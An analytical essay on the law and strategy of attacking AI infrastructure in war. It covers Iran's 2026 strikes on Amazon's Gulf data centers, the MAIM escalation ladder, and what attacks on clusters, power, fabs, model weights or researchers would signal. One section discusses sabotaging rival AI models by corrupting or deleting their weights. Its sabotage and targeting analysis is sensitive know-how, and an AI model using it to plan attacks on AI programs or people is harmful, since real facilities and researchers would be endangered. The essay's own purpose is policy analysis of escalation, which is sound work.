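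### The law on attacking electricity

An attack on an ordinary power plant has to pass the same legal tests as the attacks on South Pars and Ras Laffan, because the laws of war have no special rule for such plants. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, among other things, that the attack offer a definite military advantage. Most grids supply both barracks and hospitals, so disputes are usually about the harm to civilians. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that, even where an installation might have been a military target, the expected harm to civilians clearly exceeded the military advantage.

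The attacker also has to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If a short blackout would disable the enemy's radars as effectively as bombing the plant, this rule favors the blackout. Lawyers disagree about how much later harm an attacker has to consider, such as the disease that followed the sewage failures in Iraq, but it is hard to see why an attacker should be able to ignore deaths that engineers could predict.

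Cyberattacks have raised the narrower question of whether switching something off is an "attack" at all. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts counted a loss of function as damage if the victim has to replace physical parts. The Red Cross takes the broader view that disabling a system is enough. Under the experts' view, a blackout that left every part intact might escape the rules on attacks, unless the attacker could expect it to injure or kill people, as would usually be the case in a large city with patients on dialysis.

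An attack must offer a military advantage to be legal, and frightening a government into negotiations does not count as one. This is awkward for an attacker that wants to send a message. NATO therefore justified the blackout of May 2 by its effect on the Yugoslav army, even while Shea was boasting about the light switch. An attacker that wants its blackout to be legal has to describe it as a military operation, which may strengthen the victim's suspicion that troops are on their way.

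## The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the Iran war, something hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's division for renting out computing power and storage. Amazon's first notice to customers, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire. Firefighters had cut the power, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn it back on. The outage looked temporary that day, but in September Amazon announced that it could not recover the data stored only in that part of its network.

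Iranian drones had caused the fire. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* describes the attacks as possibly the first on such facilities in wartime. That is probably too broad, since Microsoft reported that Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center in 2022. But the Gulf attacks are the first wartime strikes known to have targeted commercial data centers.

### Fire, water and lost data

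*Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) quotes a March 2 notice in which Amazon said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and another had hit close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

Amazon groups its data centers into availability zones of one or more buildings so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE had three zones, and the strikes badly impaired two of them at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard recovery plans failed as a result. On March 3 at least 25 Amazon services were still disrupted and at least 34 were running poorly, including basic ones for computing, storage and databases.

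Everyday apps in the Gulf stopped working, and some banks had trouble. EnterpriseAM, a news site that had to restore its own website, listed the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa among the businesses affected. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive.

Amazon reported another disruption from drone activity in Bahrain on March 23, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations*. In April a second zone failed, and Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region became unavailable. By then most customers had moved their work to other countries, as Amazon had been urging.

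On September 15, Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). It said it had tried every option for restoring what customers had not moved in time. In the UAE, it could not restore anything stored only in the zone that had caught fire on March 1, and it was still working on the other two zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in both countries. Amazon promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

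The loss was permanent only for customers who had no copy elsewhere. Most companies restored their backups or copied data that they could still reach. Whether the fire's effect was reversible therefore depended on how each company had stored its files. An attacker that wanted to interrupt a data center's work without lasting harm could hardly have known this in advance.

Iran has also claimed attacks on Microsoft sites, but this should be treated as an unconfirmed claim because Amazon's notices confirm damage only to Amazon's sites.

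### The reasons Iran gave

Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) adds that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

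Neither fact shows that the buildings Iran hit were doing military work. Amazon has data centers on several continents, and a request from an American officer in the Gulf could go to a computer in Virginia. If a contract with the Pentagon were enough to make a data center a military target, every Amazon data center in the world would be one. Israel's argument about South Pars had the same flaw.

Iran's stated reasons for attacking or threatening data centers also changed over the year.

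| Date | Attack or threat | Reason or condition Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 and 2 | Drones hit two Amazon sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain | Amazon supported the US military |
| March 31 | The Guard named 18 companies as "legitimate targets" | Suspected support for American intelligence, communications and AI |
| April 3 | A military spokesman threatened technology companies in the region with American shareholders | If the United States attacked Iran's power plants |
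| Late November | Mohsen Rezaei threatened data centers that US companies are building in the region | If the United States restarted the war |

Asia Society's *Iran Is Hitting Data Centers* describes the March 31 warning, which still concerned what the companies did for the United States. Three days later the spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of companies with American shareholders (Tom's Hardware, *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*, 2026). Iran may still have believed its original explanation, but its later threats were based on American shareholders, which a company can have without having any military customers.

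### Punishment, cost or convenience

Analysts have offered other explanations for the strikes. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to hurt the Gulf states that host American forces, use up their scarce air defenses and impose economic costs on its enemies. Goldman (2026), a CNN journalist, likewise describes a strategy of responding to military force with economic damage. Iran was also attacking its neighbors' refineries and tourist attractions. The tourist attractions had no military computing to target, which supports the view that the data centers were part of a wider effort to punish Gulf governments.

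The Gulf governments had also sided with the United States in its technology rivalry with China. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Emirati company G42 had to phase out equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei before Washington would approve exports of American chips to it. G42 was later one of only two non-American firms on the Guard's target list. Iran could therefore have seen the data centers as symbols of an alliance with the United States, whether or not they were used for military work.

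Iran may instead have wanted to hurt American companies financially. Amazon could easily absorb the direct cost, since it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Investors' fears could matter more. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran chose the sites to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, but failed to do so.

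The simplest explanation is that Amazon's buildings were within reach. Iran could not bomb data centers in the United States, but the UAE is just across the Gulf. Data centers are also protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). Iranian weapons were striking many places in and around Dubai on March 1. The drone that damaged Amazon's site in Bahrain did not hit it directly, so it may have been aimed at something else.

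Convenience probably explains why Iran chose the Gulf, but not why it repeatedly targeted Amazon. Days after its warning of March 31, the Guard claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company facility after an Iranian attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*. On July 21 the Guard said it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again (The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran*, 2026). Amazon said customers had been unable to use its Bahrain cloud region since April. An attack in July could have delayed repairs or embarrassed Bahrain's government, but it could hardly have interrupted much work for the US military.

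An Emirati minister could reasonably have concluded that Iran's aims toward the UAE were limited. Iran appeared to want the Gulf states to stop helping Washington, and its attack on an Amazon data center did not suggest that it wanted to overthrow their governments. People whose banking apps had stopped working may have been less sure that Iran's aims were limited.

### No rule against attacking data centers

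On March 11, a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard, according to CSIS. Goldman apparently means this strike when he writes that the United States answered Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data center. The exchange might have led to a limit on such attacks, since "no data centers" would have been about as clear a rule as "no desalination plants".

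No such rule took hold, however. Iranian state media circulated a list of enemy technology sites, and the Guard's threats and claims continued. One reason may be that the six Gulf monarchies stood to lose far more than Iran from attacks on data centers. They have about 115 such centers, according to a market research firm cited in Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. They also stood to lose far more from attacks on desalination plants, because they depend on them for water. But Iran had denied attacking those plants, which made it easy to stop. It had openly claimed the attacks on Amazon and given a reason for them, so stopping would have looked more like a concession.

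### Data centers as hostages

Axios wrote in April that data centers "can be held hostage". Stargate, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi that Small Wars Journal (2026) describes as a $30 billion OpenAI project, is an example. In his threat of April 3, Zolfaghari used satellite images of the campus and said Iran would act if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. The Amazon sites were not hostage targets in the sense used here, because Iran destroyed much of their value without first naming a demand that, if met, would have spared them.

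This was a fairly clear offer to spare one valuable target in exchange for another. The two sides agreed on a ceasefire five days later, and Iran is not known to have struck the campus. But strikes had reportedly hit some Iranian power plants before the truce. Iran may have decided those strikes were too minor to count, or it may have been unable or unwilling to attack Stargate. Trump's threat against Kharg's oil terminal had a similar weakness.

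Iran repeated the threat in the fall. In October, Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) said that another American attack could put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk. Then, in an interview with CNN, Rezaei threatened the AI data centers that American companies are building in the region. Rezaei commanded the Revolutionary Guard from 1981 to 1997 and has headed Iran's Supreme National Security Council since August. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet", he said, as quoted in Cook's (2026) Newsweek report of November 30, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*. He predicted a crisis worse than the one that followed the Wall Street crash of 1929.

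Rezaei threatened sites that Iran had so far left standing and named a condition for sparing them, so these sites are now hostage targets. Iran can also expect the threat to grow as the Gulf builds more data centers. Saudi Arabia alone plans about 3.8 gigawatts of capacity. Iran therefore loses little by waiting, and its restraint toward unfinished sites is weak evidence of what it will do later.

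One problem with the threat is that its condition is vague. Cook describes it as fresh American strikes on Iran, while CNN's own text, carried in WSVN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*, refers to Trump restarting the war. The United States was still making occasional strikes that it called limited or defensive, including one that Sunday on an unmanned Iranian vessel laying mines. If these counted, Iran would have to attack the data centers immediately or appear to be bluffing.

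Rezaei also said that Iran was preparing to break the American blockade. CNN pointed out that the war could restart if American forces fired on Iranian ships attempting this. Washington might therefore decide against a new war and still lose the data centers because of something Iran did first. The threat gives Washington little of the assurance that Schelling thought coercion needs.

The Gulf data centers also matter less to the United States than Rezaei claimed. About half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN thought that sustained attacks could seriously harm Gulf economies but would not bring down the American one. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will account for about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Data centers in the United States are much harder for Iran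 to reach.

Iran's best hope may be to influence Washington through the Gulf governments, which are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure. Three of them helped persuade Trump to hold off on strikes in August, and they might do the same to protect their data centers. But Gulf News warns that carrying out the threat would damage Iran's relations with its neighbors, and Iran would then have trouble getting their help again.

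### Cloud sites in a third country

Amazon's cloud regions in Bahrain and the UAE served ordinary businesses, and neither was an AI cluster where a rival power was training its most advanced model. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a government would react to losing such a cluster. The UAE lost services that many companies could move abroad, whereas a government racing to build powerful AI might lose months of work it considered vital to its security. It would also have to judge the aims of an enemy that had attacked it directly, while Gulf ministers could believe that Iran's main quarrel was with Washington.

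The UAE's response to the attacks shows that a government can protect its AI projects instead of abandoning them. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data center project and considering dispersed sites, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings. This fits Soliman's argument that Iran failed to end the Gulf's ambitions, though it did make them more complicated and probably more expensive. A buried campus would be harder for Iran to threaten. It might also look more military to other governments, as Fordow did to Hegseth, even if its owners buried it only to protect it from drones.

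## What a strike on each part of an AI program would convey

A state that wanted to stop a rival from building powerful AI could attack other things besides data centers.

An AI cluster is a large group of linked AI chips in a data center, which developers use to train or run AI models. During a training run, which can last weeks or months, the cluster processes a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Fabs are the factories that make the chips. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington research center, the current route to breakthroughs in AI depends on amassing such chips. The Hoover Institution (2026) also lists electricity, advanced fabs and elite engineers among the things a country needs to compete in AI.

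An enemy could attack the clusters, their power supply, the chip fabs, the model weights or the researchers. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's most advanced training cluster, so any claim about how the victim would react is an inference from other wars.

### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task, by threatening to sabotage their projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. A government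 that expected sabotage would have less reason to race ahead. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

The paper arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. From lowest to highest, they are espionage, covert sabotage (such as spoiling a training run), overt cyberattacks (for example, on a data center's cooling system or nearby power plants), physical attacks on data centers, and wider hostilities.

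The paper also advises states to build large data centers far from cities and to spare data centers that only serve consumers. Remote sites would make the limits of an attack easier to see, since a missile that hits a data center in a desert was clearly not aimed at a suburb. An attacker would find it harder to show that it was sparing consumer services, because a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The attacker would need inspections or good spies to tell the difference.

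*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the steps of the escalation ladder as a way for states to communicate. A state can escalate its interventions to show growing discomfort with a rival's project, and if other communication fails, it can use an early attack to tell the rival that it has crossed a line. The paper also says that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. That may be true of deterrence, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it can't judge the attacker's aims, and if it thinks a training run failed because of a software bug, it won't receive any message. Covert sabotage might slow a project, but it is therefore a poor way to signal limited aims.

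Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a similar escalation ladder in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They list cyberattacks and corrupted models, and "in more extreme cases" the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. They want to avoid large jumps in severity between steps, and they ask how a state could show that its strikes would hit only data centers and spare population centers.

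These ladders mostly rank methods of attack, but a victim would also care about the target. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists cooling systems and power plants together as targets of overt cyberattacks, although disabling a power plant may cut off a city's water and disabling a remote data center's cooling probably won't. A cyberattack that blacked out a region would rank below a missile strike on one isolated building, but it would probably frighten far more people. The paper's ladder also omits attacks on researchers, so it doesn't show whether killing them would be more or less serious than bombing a cluster.

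### Clusters

A remote cluster used only to train one model is the closest AI equivalent of the Osirak reactor. The attacker can confirm that it has destroyed the cluster, and the victim can see a plausible reason to attack only that target. The victim's ministers would probably conclude that the attacker wanted to stop that training run, especially if the attacker had already complained about it.

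Recovery would be slow. Six months after Iran's first strikes, Amazon had not restored its two damaged cloud regions in the Gulf, though the war there was continuing. A government that lost a cluster would also have to replace thousands of scarce chips. Barnett and Scher say the time needed to build an AI data center still needs research, so any estimate is rough, but recovery seems likely to take at least several months.

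The limits of a strike on a large data center would be easy to see, because such facilities are hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls them costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest ones give off too much heat to be easily built underground. The victim's engineers could confirm within hours that nothing else nearby had been hit.

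An attack on a cluster that also served the armed forces would be much harder to interpret. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares such clusters to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and predicts that they will become plausible targets as armies adopt AI. It adds that because AI has both civilian and military uses, an attacker might also want to damage an industry. If the cluster helped to plan air defense or process warnings of a nuclear attack, the country attacked would have good reason to fear that the strike was meant to disarm it before a larger one.

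Owners can't settle whether a site is a commercial or a government target by calling it commercial, because rivals may not accept that description. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that the industry's description of data centers as neutral infrastructure no longer holds. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI company, as an extension of American state power. An attacker might therefore bomb a company's cluster believing it was a government project, while the public in the attacked country saw an attack on a business.

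The reaction to a recent American report shows how quickly discussion of striking one target can spread to others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how competition between the United States and China might change if either develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, its lead author, Jacob Stokes, wrote that a state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He put missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an editorial response from a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries are nuclear powers. It also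 warned about supercomputers, chip plants, power grids and communications hubs, though it was responding to the option of striking data centers.

This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would think after a real attack, since a state newspaper has reason to make an American think tank sound as threatening as possible. But it suggests that Beijing would not automatically accept the distinction between bombing one cluster and attacking the country's technology in general.

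The victim would also look at the attacker's own AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be self-defense because it preserves a balance of power against a state trying to dominate the rest. This argument is convincing only if the attacker isn't seeking dominance itself. If the attacker destroyed a rival's cluster and went on training its own most advanced model, the rival's ministers would reasonably suspect that it wanted to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. The same problem would weaken any assurance the attacker gave with the strike.

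### Power supply

An attacker could also stop a training run by cutting off the cluster's electricity. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training, so after a short outage they would lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to restart. The effect would be reversible, and if the power line served only that site, few other people would notice.

Briefly cutting a data center's power may be the best way to show that an attack is limited, but the victim has to recognize it as an attack. Many data centers have backup generators, so a brief outage might have little effect, or the operator might blame an ordinary fault. The attacker could announce what it had done, as NATO did in Serbia in 1999, but it would then have to accept responsibility for an attack on another state's territory.

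A strike on a power plant would convey a different message if the plant also supplied a city. Residents would probably think the attacker wanted to hurt them, and the government might fear an invasion until the power came back, as in any urban blackout. A small AI project might have no separate power supply to attack, which is another reason for building large clusters at remote sites.

An attacker that destroyed the plant would lose the main advantage of this method, because repairs can be slow, as in Iraq after 1991. The rival's AI work might resume before the surrounding city regained power, if the cluster's owners could bring in generators or move the work to another site. The longest-lasting harm would then fall on people who had nothing to do with AI.

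### Fabs

A strike on a fab would not stop a training run in progress, because the cluster would already have its chips. If the attacker said it was responding to an urgent danger from one project, the target state's ministers would ask why it had bombed a factory whose next chips would not reach a data center for months. They would probably conclude that the attacker wanted to hold back their AI industry for years.

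An advanced chip fab would take longer to replace than any other building in an AI program. It usually takes several years to build and bring up to full production, and it needs specialized machines that few companies can make. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

Fabs that make AI chips also make chips for phones, cars and weapons. A strike on a fab would harm its other customers, so the attacker would find it difficult to claim that the strike concerned only AI. If the fab supplied the victim's armed forces, the victim could see the strike as an attempt to weaken them before a war.

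The fabs may also be in a third country. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia, and most of its production is in Taiwan. A state that wanted to slow American AI by attacking a fab would have a strong reason to attack one there. The attack would immediately harm people in Taiwan, and factories around the world would soon run short of chips. Iran's strike on Ras Laffan likewise hurt Qatar, which had not attacked Iran.

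China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a Chinese strike on a Taiwanese fab would also look like the start of an invasion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. If China attacked a fab during such a crisis, Taiwan and the United States would have little reason to believe that China's only concern was AI.

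An American strike on China's fabs could mean bombing Shanghai, one of the country's biggest cities, where SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is based and has factories. The Chinese public would be unlikely to believe that such an attack was limited, whatever the United States said about AI.

### Stolen, corrupted and deleted weights

Weights are computer files, so an attacker can copy them, change them or delete them. These acts would convey very different aims.

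Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the victim's model working, but the victim no longer has exclusive control of it and can never be sure of recovering every copy. The victim would naturally infer that the thief wants to catch up. That is compatible with limited aims, since a state planning to destroy a rival's AI industry would have less need of a copy, though it might still steal one first.

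*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the United States commit in advance to specific responses to the theft of weights and to attacks on AI infrastructure, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It proposes keeping the detailed policy mostly classified and publishing a shorter, vaguer one. Vague wording leaves Washington more choice in how to respond, but rivals may not be able to tell whether stealing a model would bring the same response as bombing the cluster that trained it. A separate public rule for theft would make the difference clearer.

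Some spying might make an attack less likely. Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence by sabotage requires security good enough to keep out terrorists and other groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. A rival that can see a project is harmless has less reason to bomb it. But a company that finds an intruder in its network usually can't tell whether the intruder came to look, to steal or to sabotage, so spying meant to reassure the spy's government could alarm the company's government.

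An attacker could corrupt a model by altering its weights or interfering with its training so that it performed badly. If the victim didn't notice the tampering, it would blame its own engineers. If it noticed, it would have to work out when the tampering began and which saved copies were still clean. Recovery might take days if the tampering was recent, or months if every good copy had been overwritten.

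Corrupting a model is probably the worst of these methods for signaling limited aims, because the victim cannot see how far the damage goes. An attacker who altered one model might have altered others, including any that the armed forces use. Generals who no longer trusted their own software would have good reason to ask whether the attacker was preparing for war.

*Deletion.* Deletion is reversible if the model's owner has an intact backup that the attacker couldn't reach, and restoring the model then takes hours or days. Without one, the owner has to train the model again, which could take months even though the cluster is undamaged. Amazon's customers in the Gulf also found that recovery depended on backups.

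A model that already serves customers probably has copies in many data centers, while one still in training may have few. The attacker would rarely know how many copies there were, so it could not be sure it had destroyed them all or tell the victim with any confidence how much harm it had done. Barnett and Scher discuss a future in which states agree to delete dangerous AI systems, and verifying the deletion appears hard there too. An attacker worried about hidden backups would have a reason to hit the cluster as well, so a government that lost a model this way might well expect another attack.

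### Researchers

The Hoover Institution says that a country needs hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists, and that the electricians and other skilled workers who can build data centers are far more numerous. The group of experts looks small enough for an attacker to eliminate, but the attacker would be tempted to go on to target lower-ranking people who might replace the dead, as Israel did in its campaign against Iran's nuclear scientists.

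Killing AI researchers would probably convey wider aims than any other strike on an AI program. Their colleagues could often carry on with the current training run, so the main purpose would be to keep the country from building such systems later. New experts take years to train, but AI researchers often change companies and publish some of their methods, so the country might recover more easily than it would from losing scientists in a secret weapons program.

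If an attacker killed AI researchers, any limit on its aims would be nearly impossible to see, because it could always add names to its list. Many researchers in American companies are citizens of other countries, whose governments might respond to their deaths. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and scientists become legal targets in war if armed forces use their systems for fighting or important logistics, and leaves the question open. Most of these researchers have a stronger claim to protection than a nuclear weapons designer, because they work on general-purpose products that an army might later adopt.

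### How the targets compare

The table's entries on how a victim would interpret the attacker's aims are inferred from earlier wars. Its recovery times are rough estimates, based partly on the damage in the Gulf, Serbia and Iraq.

| Attack | Aim the victim would probably infer | Time to recover | Who else is harmed | Is the limit visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a remote cluster | Stop one project | Months or longer | Few, unless it serves customers | Yes, if the site has no military use |
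| Briefly cutting power to one site | Pause a project or give a warning | Hours or days | Almost nobody | Yes, once power returns |
| Destroying a power plant that serves a city | Hurt or weaken the country | Weeks to more than a year | Residents, hospitals, water users | Hardly |
| Destroying a fab | Hold back the AI industry for years | Years | Chip buyers worldwide, perhaps a third country | Hardly |
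| Stealing weights | Catch up | Nothing to rebuild, but the copy is gone for good | Nobody directly | Only if the victim finds out |
| Corrupting weights | Unclear, perhaps preparation for war | Days to months | Users of the model | No |
| Deleting weights | Stop one project | Hours or days with a backup, months without | Users of the model | Partly |
| Killing researchers | Deny the country advanced AI permanently | Years | Families, neighbors, other governments | No |

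### Adding a fab and researchers to a power cut

The method used for the spared refinery can show how much the choice of targets might matter. In one case, the attacker only cuts power to a remote training site. In the other, it also destroys a fab and kills several researchers from a list of names that night. An attacker with limited aims wants to stop one training run, while one with unlimited aims wants to keep the country permanently weak or overthrow its government.

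To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 crises in which the attacker has limited aims and 100 in which its aims are unlimited. Cutting the power is the entire first night's attack in 40 of the limited crises and 20 of the unlimited ones. The combined attack happens in only 2 of the limited crises but in 20 of the unlimited ones, and in the rest the attacker does something else.

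| First night's attack | Limited crises | Unlimited crises | Belief in limited aims afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut at one remote site | 40 | 20 | 40/60, or 0.67 |
| The same power cut, a destroyed fab and killed researchers | 2 | 20 | 2/22, or 0.09 |

Cutting the power raises the victim's belief that the attacker's aims are limited only from 0.50 to 0.67, because an attacker with unlimited aims might also begin that way. Attacking the other targets as well lowers it to 0.09. Adding those targets would therefore reduce the belief far more than leaving them out would raise it.

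The result depends heavily on how often a limited attacker would carry out the combined attack. If it did so in 10 crises out of 100, perhaps because its generals panicked, the victim's belief that its enemy's aims were limited would be 10/30, or 0.33, still well below where it started. The result also depends on the victim's initial belief. If a government began with 0.90 confidence in its enemy's limited aims, its confidence would fall to 0.47 after the combined attack. If it began at 0.10, its confidence would rise only to 0.18 after the power cut alone, so even a careful attack could do little to reassure it.

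Military use of the site could remove even this small benefit. If the cluster also helped to run air defenses, an attacker planning an invasion would have much more reason to cut its power. If it did so in 40 of the unlimited crises instead of 20, the power cut would be equally common under both kinds of attacker, and the victim's belief that the attacker's aims were limited would stay at 0.50.

The combined attack is so alarming because its parts make sense together only as an attempt to prevent recovery. Cutting the power stops the current training run, destroying the fab cuts off future chips, and killing the researchers removes people who could help rebuild. An attacker that feared only the current run would gain almost nothing from the last two.

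However, a government might choose the same three targets because it sincerely believes that superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, and wants to stop the technology for many years without overthrowing anyone. The victim could hardly tell this apart from a bid for dominance by looking at the damage. The attacker's best evidence would be to stop its own most advanced training runs and let the victim's inspectors check, because a state trying to win the race would set itself back badly by doing the same.

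The victim would also learn more by waiting after the power cut than after the combined attack. If the electricity came back by morning and the next few nights were quiet, ministers would have further evidence that the attacker had stopped. A few quiet nights after the combined attack would reassure them much less, because an attacker that had already ruined the fab and killed the researchers would have less left to do.

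## Whether a visibly limited strike could slow AI development

A brief power cut at one remote training site would look limited but would delay a rival very little. Destroying the rival's fabs would delay it much longer but would look like an attack on its whole AI industry. An attacker may therefore have no way to slow a rival much while still appearing to have limited aims.

### A simulation of attacks on computing power

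A 2026 simulation estimated how long attacks on computing power would delay American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. It measured "effective" computing power, which includes software efficiency as well as the number and speed of the chips. If a better training method halves the calculations a model needs, the same chips provide twice as much effective computing power.

The simulation started with an assumed amount of effective computing power that a country would need to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. It used other researchers' forecasts of chip production and software progress to calculate when each country would have that much. It then removed some of a country's chips, recalculated the date, and counted the difference as the delay. China had about 14 percent of the world's computing power at the start, and the simulation assumed that tighter controls on imports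 and smuggling would cut this to 9 percent by the time of an attack.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing computing power caused surprisingly little delay, because the country was adding so much more each year. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its total doubles every year. An attacker destroys 90 units but leaves the chip supply alone. After one year the country has 110 units instead of 200, and after three years it has 710 instead of 800. It would reach a milestone that needs 200 units about six months late, and one that needs 800 units only about two months late. No milestone would slip by more than about 11 months. (This leaves out software, which would also improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.)

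Attacking the chip supply delayed progress nearly ten times as much at its peak, since most of the chips a country will need do not exist yet. But this worked mainly if the attack came early, because by the time a government had good evidence that a rival's models were dangerous, the rival had already installed most of the chips it needed.

| Attack in the simulation | Delay | Aim the victim would probably infer |
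|---|---|---|
| Destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing computing power | Little | Cripple the current AI industry |
| Destroying the chip supply | Nearly ten times as much at its peak, if early | Hold back the AI industry for years |
| Both | About the same peak, but late attacks work better | Hold back the AI industry for years |
| Both, then destroying 90 percent of new computing power every month | The longest | Keep the country permanently without advanced AI |

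The simulation did not cover the inferred aims in the last column, which come from the wars and crises already described. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed a country by more than three years.

Even the mildest attack in the table would not look limited. The author estimates that a delay of several years would require destroying several dozen sites, including data centers on the rival's home territory. A strike on a single cluster, which a victim might recognize as limited, would slow AI development even less than the attacks in the first row.

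An attacker that has to return every month to destroy new chips also cannot show that it has finished by ceasing to attack, as Israel could after its strikes in 1981 and 2007. This is true even if the attacker sincerely wants only to stop one technology.

As at Osirak, the best time to attack would also come before there was enough evidence to justify it. An attacker trying to stop superintelligence by destroying fabs would have to act years before anyone could show that the chips were for something dangerous, so few governments would accept its explanation.

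### Would the rival keep building?

The simulation assumes that the victim sticks to its construction plans regardless of cost. The author concedes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings that might be bombed, and that the government might have to step in. Otherwise, the delay could be much longer. Governments have tended to persist after attacks, however. The UAE responded to the attacks on Amazon by considering buried and dispersed sites, and Saddam spent far more on nuclear weapons after Osirak than before. But neither had to replace private investment on the scale of that in the American AI industry.

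The simulation also assumes that software keeps improving quickly, partly because AI systems take over more of the research, which is why no simulated attack could block superintelligence indefinitely. If software improved more slowly, chips would matter more and a strike would cause a longer delay. But a rival would also be less frightening, because the fear of a sudden, decisive lead comes largely from the prospect of AI improving itself. So a strike would probably cause the least delay when software was improving quickly, which is also when it would be most tempting.

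The assumption that most reduces the strikes' effect is that the victim would pool its surviving chips. Its government is assumed to give 90% of them, and 90% of all later chips, to the leading AI company, which would use them only for research. This would nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centers and fabs. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading company could even have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

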